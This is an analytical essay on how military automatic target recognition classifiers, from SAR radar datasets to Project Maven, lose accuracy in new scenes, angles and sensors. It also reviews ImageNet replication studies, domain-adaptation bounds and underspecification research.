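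The Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), it contains about 1,300 pairs of images in ten classes. Each pair consists of a real radar image and a simulated one made with the same settings. Classifiers that Inkawhich and colleagues trained on the simulated images correctly identified almost 95% of the real ones.

SAMPLE makes the task easier than it would be in a war. Its makers used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to make the simulated images match the real ones (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025, *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*). It also covers only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle, leaving out the views from straight ahead, behind and the side, which may be the hardest.

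*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a slightly harder version of the test, in which the real vehicles were no longer centred in the image and, for two of the ten classes, differed from the 3D models. The best accuracy fell from about 90% to 49%. Adding randomly shifted copies of the simulated images to the training data raised accuracy to 66%. These changes are small compared with what a classifier might meet in combat, and the paper still calls the harder test a very favourable scenario.

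Better training methods have recovered much of the loss. In their 2025 and 2026 papers, Camus and colleagues trained on simulated images from all sides and tested on real MSTAR images. They used ordinary 3D models from the internet without adjusting them to match the real vehicles. During training they randomly varied the ground, noise, resolution and vehicle position, and they averaged the outputs of several networks. Accuracy was 86% with training images from one simulator and almost 88% with images from two. Delhommé and colleagues, who also trained only on simulated images, had earlier reached about 71%.

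These networks never saw MSTAR's grass in training, so they can't have used the background shortcut of memorising which patch of grass goes with which vehicle. Their accuracy of 86% to 88% suggests that radar echoes from a vehicle alone are enough to identify it most of the time. The gap of about 11 points from the usual 99% has several possible causes, including errors in the 3D models and the loss of the grass as a clue. The ground accounts for some of the gap, since accuracy in the 2026 experiments dropped by more than 4 points when the simulated training images didn't vary how pulses bounced between the vehicle and the soil.

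The simulations still copied the resolution and noise of the MSTAR radar. A military trying to recognise an enemy vehicle could copy those of its own radar, since it knows its own sensor.

### New scenes, sensors and angles

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles. The images cover a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, at four depression angles. The radar used two frequency bands and four polarizations (combinations of the directions in which the radio waves vibrate when sent and received). The dataset has about 97,000 images, or 194,000 counting both versions of each.

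Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on part of this collection and tested them on the rest. Each row of the table gives the accuracy of whichever network did best in that test.

| Change between training and test | Training images | Test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random 70% | Remaining 30% | 96.4% |
| Frequency band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% |
| Polarization | One | The other three | 84.6% |
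| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Scene | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 33.6% |
| Side facing the radar | 0–60° | 60–360° | 29.0% |

Changing the sensor's settings lowered accuracy by between 7 and 12 percentage points, while changing the angle or the scene lowered it by more than 50. Accuracy fell much further with a new depression angle than with a new polarization, and the amount of training data can't be the reason, because both tests used 24,361 training images. The polarization test was probably easier partly because the radar recorded several polarizations of the same vehicle from the same position. The 96.4% may be too high for a similar reason, since a random split can put near-copies of one view in both the training and test sets.

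The results in the table come from more than one network. SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, had the highest score under unchanged conditions but scored only 19.5% in new scenes. HDANet scored 33.6% in new scenes but only 89.1% under unchanged conditions, so a buyer who compared the two only under unchanged conditions would have chosen the one that did worse in new scenes.

Accuracy also fell unevenly within each test. ConvNeXt, trained at 15 degrees, scored 63.2% at 30 degrees and 21.3% at 60 degrees. When the networks were trained only on views between 0 and 60 degrees, the best of them scored 46.7% on views between 300 and 360 degrees but 20.3% on views between 240 and 300 degrees. The views from 300 to 360 degrees were probably easier because a vehicle's left side nearly mirrors its right.

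Liu and colleagues suspected that cluttered backgrounds caused the failure in new scenes. Shaya tested this by hiding either the vehicle or its surroundings, as he had with MSTAR:

| What the network saw | Scenes used in training | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Surroundings only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The surroundings were a strong clue in familiar scenes but nearly useless in new ones, where guessing gives 2.5% accuracy. Hiding them raised accuracy in new scenes by only 8 of the 74 points the network had lost, so they had been misleading it but explained only part of the drop. Shaya left a square 80 pixels wide visible, while the typical vehicle fitted in a box 45 pixels wide, so the images still showed a good deal of unfamiliar ground. Buildings and trees also hid parts of some vehicles or added their own echoes.

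Pretraining on radar images didn't stop SARATR-X from using the background to identify vehicles. With the vehicle hidden, it was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than ConvNeXt on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, while the two were about equally accurate on whole images. Shaya suggests that the pretraining may have taught SARATR-X to model terrain well, but he hasn't tested this.

### How the angle loss grows

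Shaya also measured how accuracy falls as the difference between the training and test angles grows. He always trained the network on 230 images of each vehicle type, whether they came from one depression angle or several. Networks trained on one angle scored between 83% and 89% when tested at that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, accuracy averaged 57%. It fell to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45.

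Adding training angles didn't help unless they were closer to the test angle. A network trained on 30-degree images scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, and one trained on both 30- and 60-degree images scored 71.3%. Adding 15-degree images instead of 60-degree ones lowered the score to 63.9%, because they replaced more useful images. More angles might help if the total number of images also grew, but Shaya didn't test this.

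Targets were hardest to recognise at the steepest angle, 60 degrees, when the classifier had been trained at other angles. Shaya suggests that this is because shadows and the strongest reflections change fastest at steep angles. Shadows are unlikely to be the reason, since they change most at shallow angles. The shadow of a 2.5-metre vehicle shrinks by 5 metres between 15 and 30 degrees, but by only about 1 metre between 45 and 60.

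Gaps in the set of reference images produced a more worrying result. Shaya trained the network on all 40 vehicle types at 15 degrees but on only 30 of them at 60 degrees, then tested it at 60 degrees. It recognised 68.6% of the images of those 30 types but only 9.0% of the images of the other ten. When trained without any images at 60 degrees, it had scored 22.4%. It misidentified almost 90% of the images of the ten missing types as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at that angle, apparently because it had learned to associate the steep view with those vehicles.

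An operator who tried this classifier on the 30 well-covered types would have little reason to suspect a problem with the others. In a war, the type with missing images could easily be a new enemy vehicle or a civilian truck that nobody thought to include. Because the radar's viewing angle is known, Shaya proposes that the software refer an image to an analyst when it has no reference images of a candidate vehicle from a similar angle.

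### The size of the loss in a real mission

In these experiments, accuracy in new conditions dropped by anything from a few points to more than half, depending on what changed and how finely the classifier had to distinguish vehicles. A change from 17 to 30 degrees reduced the accuracy of the methods in the 2020 survey by almost nothing when they had to separate three very different vehicles. A 15-degree change reduced the accuracy of Shaya's network by roughly 30 points when it had to separate 40 types, many of them similar. A classifier that only has to tell armoured vehicles from trucks might lose less accuracy, but these experiments didn't test that.

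Armed forces can reduce the loss in accuracy by training on many scenes and angles, whereas the ATRNet-STAR tests deliberately left whole conditions out of the training data. But each test changed only one condition, and a real mission may change the scene, the angle and the vehicle together. The ATRNet-STAR team also made no attempt to hide the vehicles, parked them some distance apart, and collected most of the images on dry nights with light wind.

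The experiments provide little information about false alarms. MSTAR includes a decoy object, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that almost all researchers leave it out, so their tests contain no non-targets and can't measure a false-positive rate. Every ATRNet-STAR image also contains a vehicle. A classifier could score 99% on either collection and still mistake many sheds, rocks and pieces of farm machinery for targets.

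## Reported accuracy of systems in the field

The public accuracy figures for classifiers that armed forces have tried in the field are much rougher than those from tests on radar images, where researchers know which condition they have changed. Most of the field figures concern Project Maven and come from officials or from Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg journalist who wrote its history. They are usually round percentages, and the source rarely gives the number of objects or defines a correct answer.

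### Maven's first weeks

The earliest figures date from December 2017. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes software that marked people, cars and types of building in video from the ScanEagle, a small drone, at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. The software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and around 80% just over a week in, after several updates. These percentages are unattributed, but the article's main source is Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw Project Maven at the time.

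The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. Shanahan said the software needed updates because the surroundings were new. Engineers had trained it on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but this site had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that some of the training videos lacked.

A gain from 60% to 80% accuracy in about a week strongly supports fielding early and repairing in use, if it reflects a real improvement. But if the team measured the later score on video it had already used to correct the software, the score would partly reflect memorisation. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated the 80% figure and left out the 60%.

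Manson's history describes much worse performance in the same period. Kraus, citing the book, reports that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a magazine review of the book, the software in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, it identified trees as people and rocks as buildings.

The two accounts may describe different places. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

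Both accounts could be true of the same video. Suppose 100 people and vehicles appear in it, and the software correctly marks 80 of them but also puts 120 boxes on clouds, trees and rocks. An official could report that the software identified 80% of the real objects, while an operator could complain that 120 of its 200 boxes, or 60%, were wrong.

With video, testers can also choose whether to count frames or objects. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says the first algorithms assessed each frame separately, so boxes flickered on and off and distracted the operators. Suppose a truck is in view for 300 frames and the software marks it in 180 of them. Its recall is 60% if the tester counts frames and 100% if the tester counts trucks.

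Reported accuracy also depends on the number of classes. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson describes an early case in which Microsoft, one of Maven's suppliers, found subclasses too hard and cut the list to two, people and vehicles. The detail that separates one kind of object from another can be as small as three pixels. Merging classes raises a score without improving the software. If a classifier finds 100 vehicles but confuses cars with trucks in 30 cases, it scores 70% with separate classes and 100% with a single "vehicle" class. Merging also discards information that a commander needs, such as the distinction between men, women and children that Maven's backers had wanted the software to make.

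A coarse label such as "vehicle" can be correct and still contribute to a mistaken attack. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were on their way home, and Shabibi describes them as farm labourers who had finished a day's work at an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The software's detection would count as correct in a test of vehicle detection.

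### From Afghanistan to the Philippines

The most quoted figures for a change of terrain compare Afghanistan with the Philippines. Models with "70% success rates" in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy*, because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert "couldn't recognize anything" in the Philippines and fell to 30% accuracy or lower. She blamed unfamiliar objects as well as the green background. She didn't repeat the 70% figure in that interview, so it is less well supported than the 30% figure.

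It is unclear what "success" means here. If it means recall, the software missed three in ten targets in Afghanistan and seven in ten in the Philippines. If it means precision, operators saw about 4 wrong detections for every 10 correct ones in Afghanistan and about 23 in the Philippines. Precision also depends on how many targets there are, so part of such a fall could have come from fewer targets in the jungle rather than worse recognition.

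Manson's explanation fits the radar experiments, in which networks used the ground around a vehicle as a clue and lost much of their accuracy in new scenes. But nobody has published a version of the Philippine test in which only the background changed.

Poor labels may have distorted Maven's scores as well. The team first asked military volunteers to label its images. Manson told The Wire China that their work was inconsistent and that some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the pictures. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now runs part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, and Manson says problems remain. Label errors affect testing as well as training. If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect classifier will score only 90%.

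### Tanks, snow and the war in Ukraine

In 2024 Bloomberg published a comparison of the accuracy of Maven and soldiers. York (2024), in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent news article, repeats Bloomberg's finding that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate is closer to 60% and drops to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's report, describes the 60% and 84% as results "in tests", refers to "objects" rather than tanks, and says that the people were analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

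The accuracy figures for Maven often quoted in articles about Ukraine probably don't come from a count of its results in combat. If the objects were tanks, the figures look like recall: out of 100 tanks, the soldiers would find 84 and the software 60, or 30 in snow. Recall doesn't count false alarms, for which the only public figure from Ukraine is a density of ten per square kilometre. Neither summary gives the number of images or states whether the soldiers and the software were tested on the same ones.

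Manson told The Wire China that Maven's detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% at the start of the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The algorithms couldn't recognise tanks or find objects in the snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing what a strike had destroyed.

US forces then collected more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes staff calling Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms and having them retrained overnight. The scores "started to come back up", though she doesn't say how far. She adds that the recovery took time, which a military may not have in the opening days of a war.

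Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and in 2021 and 2022 the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to two dozen for Ukraine. If it chose them by test score, those scores were probably too high. For example, if all 1,500 had a true recall of 50% and the team tested each on a different set of 100 tanks, the best two dozen would average above 60% by luck alone, then about 50% on the next 100 tanks. Testing the selected algorithms again on new data would remove this error.

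Maven clearly became useful in Ukraine. By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing Ukraine "points of interest", a phrase it used to avoid calling them targets, and Kraus reports that the record for one day was 267. Manson told Democracy Now! that Ukrainian forces hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans pointed it out. Calculating Maven's accuracy would require knowing how many of the 267 points were wrong and how many launchers the software missed.

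Maven's reported accuracy was 10–30% in 2022 and 60% in 2024, but these figures don't reliably show improvement because the 60% may come from easier images or a different task. If the figures are comparable, the 30% accuracy in snow in 2024 suggests that the software still performed badly in one of the conditions where it had failed two years earlier.

### The Air Force missile test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target classifier. The software first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at an oblique angle. It then had to find several missiles using a different sensor that looked from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90%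 Success Rate*.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so this account doesn't show how much each contributed to the failure. The result is believable, because a new angle alone cut accuracy by more than half in the radar experiments. But the classifier might have worked from the new angle and failed because of the sensor.

Simpson was more worried by the software's confidence than by its accuracy. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said, and he blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. He might have meant that the average confidence score was 0.9, or that the software gave a high score to 90% of its answers. Either way, the scores would have been little help to an operator. Raising the confidence threshold normally removes the most doubtful detections, but here it would have left in most of the wrong answers.

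Simpson said only that the software had performed well when conditions were perfect, so the size of the drop in accuracy is unknown. The 90% figure was the software's confidence in the new conditions, though people sometimes misread the story as a fall from 90% accuracy to 25%.

The only evidence for this case is his spoken account. He didn't give the number of images or define "accurate", which could have meant missed missiles, false alarms or both. Retellings add no evidence and can introduce errors. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* misreports the surface-to-surface missile as a surface-to-air missile and the software's confidence as a "90% confidence interval", which is a different statistical concept.

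### When the opponent changes the target

No one was known to be trying to fool the software in any of these cases, but an enemy in a war has good reason to try. Hiding real tanks lowers a classifier's recall, and deploying decoys lowers its precision. A classifier that flags a good decoy is doing what its developers trained it to do, because the decoy looks like a tank. Developers can measure this error only if their test set contains decoys labelled as non-targets.

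People also mistake decoys for real targets. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces set out dummy tanks and bridges, and NATO aircrews bombed some of them. In Ukraine, both armies use copies of expensive weapons to draw fire, and crews add screens and extra armour that change a vehicle's outline. These episodes show that deception works, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate for software, because it is impossible to tell from a missile strike on a decoy whether a person or a classifier picked the target.

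Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes an informal trial in which DARPA engineers trained software to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. The Marines then tried to approach it undetected, and all of them succeeded because they moved or looked unlike anything in its training data. A DARPA official recalled the trial later. It shows how badly a detector can do against people who have had a chance to study it, but it doesn't provide an error rate for ordinary use.

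*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The military projects in GAO's sample included target-recognition software and a counter-camouflage project.

In claims about Ukrainian drones, "precision" can refer to steering rather than recognition. York cites a CNN report in which an unnamed source said that AI let long-range drones strike within metres of their targets despite jamming. The source described drones that carry satellite and terrain data and follow a flight plan that people had set in advance. They were attacking oil refineries and other large industrial sites whose positions were already known, so striking within metres of a target does not show that the drones could recognise it.

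A weapon can also strike the wrong target even when it lands exactly where someone aimed it. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. The building had stood inside a naval base compound until a wall separated it from the base, sometime between 2013 and 2016. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer regards the strike as an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare. This opinion doesn't establish that a classifier failed. Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was still investigating at the end of March whether Maven had played any part.

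### Whether newer versions are better

Supporters of military AI can reasonably object that most of these figures describe early software. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven day to day until late 2021, deliberately pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in wars. Manson (2026) explains in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, that he believed using AI before it was reliable was the only way to improve it. His plan would produce poor early accuracy figures. Manson also warns that an early case doesn't represent the algorithms of 2026.

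There is some evidence of improvement. Executive Gov (2025) reports that NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency had kept up with demand partly by continuously working on the accuracy and efficiency of its models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* adds that NGA has created formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from Maven. Accreditation is a good sign, but an accredited model could have almost any error rate, depending on the threshold the agency set.

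Many of the other recent numbers measure speed or volume. An official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* said latency, the delay before the software produces its detections, had improved by 80% in a year. Computer vision helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran.

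Faster targeting can produce more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models have since raised it to 5,000. If 5% of the targets were wrong at each stage, the number of errors per day would rise from under 5 to 250.

The newest accounts of accuracy concern ships. In 2023 the Maven team began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and in the summer of 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. A demonstration does not establish how often the software succeeds. Manson told The Wire China that the project had met many problems and that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. A drop of spray on the lens could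 make the software lose track of a ship if the drone boat carrying it had only one camera.

Putting the software on weapons has been harder still. Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones the US is developing for a war in the Pacific. Some of the reasons were unrelated to accuracy: the algorithms arrived late, they were difficult to install on many different drones, and the drone makers preferred their own. She also says that some officials would accept more errors at sea than in a city, because a wrong detection at sea is less likely to lead to civilian deaths.

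Civilian deaths are a poor measure of a classifier's accuracy because they also depend on how many strikes commanders order and where. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven's introduction and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This is a fair challenge to people who promised that Maven would save lives, but it doesn't show whether the classifier was accurate, partly because the number of US strikes that used Maven is secret.

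Maven's software had already improved in the Middle East before it failed in the Philippines and again in Ukraine. Retraining raised its scores in the place where the new images were collected, but they fell when the software was next used somewhere else. This pattern is a reason to doubt that later improvements have solved the problem. Software trained on far more varied images may work better in new places in 2026, but showing this would require a score from a place where the developers had not yet collected data.

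### What the numbers support

The table gives the percentages with the wording of the source, since the wording is often the only clue to the metric.

| Setting | Figure | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | About 60%, then 80% | Objects identified "correctly" | Government Executive |
| Somalia, early use | More than 50% | Detections that were "incorrect" | Kraus, from Manson's book |
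| Air Force experiment, 2021 | About 25% | "Accurate" | Simpson's talk |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70%, then 30% | "Success rates" | *Point, click, destroy*, from Manson's book |
| Ukraine, 2022 | 10–30% before retraining | "Detection scores" | Manson, in The Wire China |
| 18th Airborne Corps, published 2024 | About 60%, or 30% in snow | Tanks identified correctly | York, from Bloomberg |

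Four of the six rows come from Manson's reporting, since she also wrote about Maven for Bloomberg, so the many articles that repeat these figures do not independently confirm them. She interviewed many people, but Kraus notes that readers might wonder whether she sometimes received a curated view. Officials who wanted Maven to look good would have had little reason to invent a drop to 30%, which makes the low figures somewhat more believable than the high ones. They could still have exaggerated the drop to make the recovery more impressive.

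None of the rows gives a sample size. If Simpson's 25% came from 3 right answers out of 12, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 57%. If it came from 300 out of 1,200, the range would be roughly 23% to 27%.

Reported accuracy in new conditions was about 30% or lower in the Philippines, in Ukraine, in snow, and with the Air Force's new sensor and angle. Maven's software did better, scoring about 60% a few days into the trial of December 2017, at a site unlike those in its training videos. In the radar experiments, the best networks scored between 29% and 43% when researchers changed the angle or the scene. Those experiments used different images and many more classes, so the similarity to the field figures is partly a coincidence, but both kinds of evidence show that a classifier can lose more than half of its accuracy in new conditions.

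It is unclear from the public cases how often classifiers lose accuracy in a new country. These cases probably overstate the usual loss, because there is little reason to report a classifier that works as well as before. For the same reason, an average of the figures in the table would be meaningless. The figures are a reason to distrust a score from one theatre of war in another until someone has measured it again there, but a commander can't use them to predict the new score.

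## Why accuracy falls in new conditions and whether the fall can be predicted

A classifier can lose accuracy in the field even if it handles each kind of scene as well as it did in testing, because the mix of scenes changes. In an invented example, a classifier that is right 95% of the time in clear views, 55% in snow and 40% when the target is camouflaged will be less accurate overall if snow and camouflage are more common in the field than in the test data.

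| Condition | Accuracy | Share of test set | Share of field images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| Snow | 55% | 8% | 30% |
| Camouflage | 40% | 2% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | | 90.7% | 66.5% |

Overall accuracy is an average weighted by each condition's share. For the same software, it is 0.90 × 95 + 0.08 × 55 + 0.02 × 40 = 90.7% on the test set and 0.40 × 95 + 0.30 × 55 + 0.30 × 40 = 66.5% in the field.

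Anyone who knew the accuracy in each condition and the mix of conditions on the mission could have predicted the 66.5% field accuracy. But the mix depends partly on how many vehicles the enemy camouflages. The 40% accuracy on camouflaged vehicles is also a weak estimate, because a test set of 1,000 images would contain only 20 camouflaged ones. If the classifier got 8 of those 20 right, its true accuracy on camouflaged vehicles could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which puts field accuracy between 60% and 74%. The table has no row for camouflaged tanks in snow, so the classifier's accuracy on them is unknown.

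Camouflaged images are scarce in practice too. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) covered 15 classes of military vehicle but found camouflaged images of only seven. It found only 69 images of multi-spectral camouflage, which also hides a vehicle from sensors other than ordinary cameras. The photographs came from the web and showed vehicles close up from the ground, so the vehicles were usually easy to find but similar types were hard to tell apart. A drone at high altitude might not detect such vehicles at all.

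### Why the clean score may be too high

Part of the apparent fall may come from a test score that was too high to begin with. Shortcuts are one cause. The radar networks that used the grass around a vehicle scored higher on the test set because the grass there was the same as in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. A developer who chooses between networks by test score alone will favour one that uses the ink.

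Near-duplicate images in the training and test sets also raise scores. If a drone camera records 30 frames a second and a developer splits the frames at random between the two sets, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set. Collections of photographs have a milder version of this problem. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports near-duplicates in the training data for 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photographs, and for 10% of those in CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes.

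Near-duplicates of training images usually have little effect on scores in photograph benchmarks. If a network gets every near-duplicate right and 90% of the other images, a 3.3% share of near-duplicates raises its score only from 90% to 90.3%. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that removing near-duplicates barely changed accuracy on ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs. The effect could be much larger for drone video, where nearly all the test frames could be near-duplicates. Developers can avoid the problem by assigning each video, place or year entirely to either the training set or the test set.

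Curators often leave ambiguous images out of test sets. If two analysts can't agree whether a blurred shape is a tank, the image has no trusted label and probably won't be included. The classifier will still encounter such images on missions. If 15% of a mission's images are ambiguous, and the classifier gets 60% of those and 95% of the rest right, its accuracy on the mission is just under 90%. Its accuracy on a test set without ambiguous images would be 95%.

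Developers may also use one test set many times, adjusting the software after each score. They can end up with a classifier that suits those particular images, even if it never trained on them.

### The second ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much the curation and repeated use of a test set matter. They built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, following the original recipe as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given object. For each of 1,000 classes, the team then chose ten images that workers had picked about as often as the original ones, and removed mislabelled images by hand.

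Networks from a decade of research lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 test images, chance would explain a difference of only about one percentage point.

Repeated use of the old test images is unlikely to have caused the fall in accuracy. If years of tuning had fitted networks to those images, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they tended to lose slightly less than the older ones. The networks' ranking also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a loss that affected every network equally. Chance would also affect results more on a military test set of a few hundred images than on ImageNet, as with the selection of two dozen Maven algorithms from 1,500.

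The way images were selected mattered much more. The team made two other test sets from the same pool of photographs, using stricter rules about how many workers had to pick an image. Compared with the original score, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set, 3.2 points lower on a set of images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the images picked most often. Changing the selection rule therefore moved average accuracy by about 14 points, even though all three sets had correct labels.

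*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found that the matched set was harder than Recht's team had intended. The team had estimated how recognisable each image was from the choices of about ten workers. The Flickr pool probably contained more hard-to-recognise images than ImageNet, which had already been filtered. A new image picked by eight of ten workers was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a hard one that had scored well by chance. When about 40 workers judged each image, they picked the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After correction for this bias, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

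The correction weakens the claim that networks lose accuracy on any new set of images, but it strengthens the point about curation, because the networks' accuracy had fallen by about 8 points on images that people recognised only slightly less often. That point applies to operational use, because nobody on a battlefield removes the images that people find hard to recognise.

### What theory can guarantee

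Computer scientists have looked for a formula that turns a test score into a guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known one in 2010. In the form given by *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020), it is:

field error ≤ test error + distance + joint error

The distance measures how different the field images are from the test images, for the purposes of a given family of classifiers. Take any two classifiers from the family and count how often they disagree with each other on each set of images. If they disagree on 4% of the test images and 29% of the field images, the gap is 25 points. The distance is the largest such gap for any pair in the family. (Some texts define it as twice this and then halve it in the formula.)

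The joint error is the lowest total of test error and field error that any single classifier in the family could achieve. If the classifier with the lowest total is wrong on 2% of the test images and 3% of the field images, the joint error is 5%. If another classifier has a test error of 5% and the distance is 25 points, its field error is at most 35%, the sum of the three.

The proof compares the fielded classifier with the one that has the lowest joint error, called the compromise here. Whenever the fielded classifier is wrong on a field image, either the compromise is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on field images is at most their rate on test images plus the distance. They can disagree on a test image only if at least one of them is wrong about it. Adding the compromise's error rate on field images, both classifiers' error rates on test images, and the distance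 gives the formula.

The formula can't be used to certify a classifier before its first mission, because only the test error is known by then. Measuring the distance requires field images, though they don't need labels. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the distance is generally hard to compute and that the guarantee is loose, since it depends on the two classifiers in the family whose rate of disagreement changes most between test and field images. A family of large neural networks may well contain two that agree on every summer image and disagree on almost every winter one. The distance is then close to 100 percentage points, so the formula doesn't rule out any field error.

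Calculating the joint error requires correct labels for field images, which the formula was meant to make unnecessary. If 20% of the images show tanks that one side has captured from the other, the distance is zero because the tanks look the same as before, but their correct label has changed from enemy to friendly. Any classifier that sees only the image must be wrong about each of these tanks either before or after the capture, so the joint error is at least 20%. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) points out that the joint error doesn't depend on which classifier the developer chooses, so a better one can't reduce it.

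### Equal scores and unequal failures

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether classifiers with the same test score do equally well in the field. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the same ImageNet photographs with the same settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets details such as a network's starting weights. The team also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much larger collection, and varied only the final stage of its training.

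They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on artificially damaged versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
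| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but most of them would have scored between 15% and 24% on pixelated ones. Their scores on ordinary photographs gave little or no indication of which copies would do best on the pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score do not determine which of many equally high-scoring networks the developer gets.

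The differences between copies are small compared with the average loss of 56 points on pixelated images. A developer who measured that loss on a few copies could have forecast it fairly well for the rest. But the differences complicate the plan to update classifiers every few hours during a war, because each retraining can produce a network with the same clean score and somewhat different weaknesses. Test results for one version therefore apply only partly to the next.

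The same team found a similar effect in ten copies of a network that detects eye disease. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Two copies with similar calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one.

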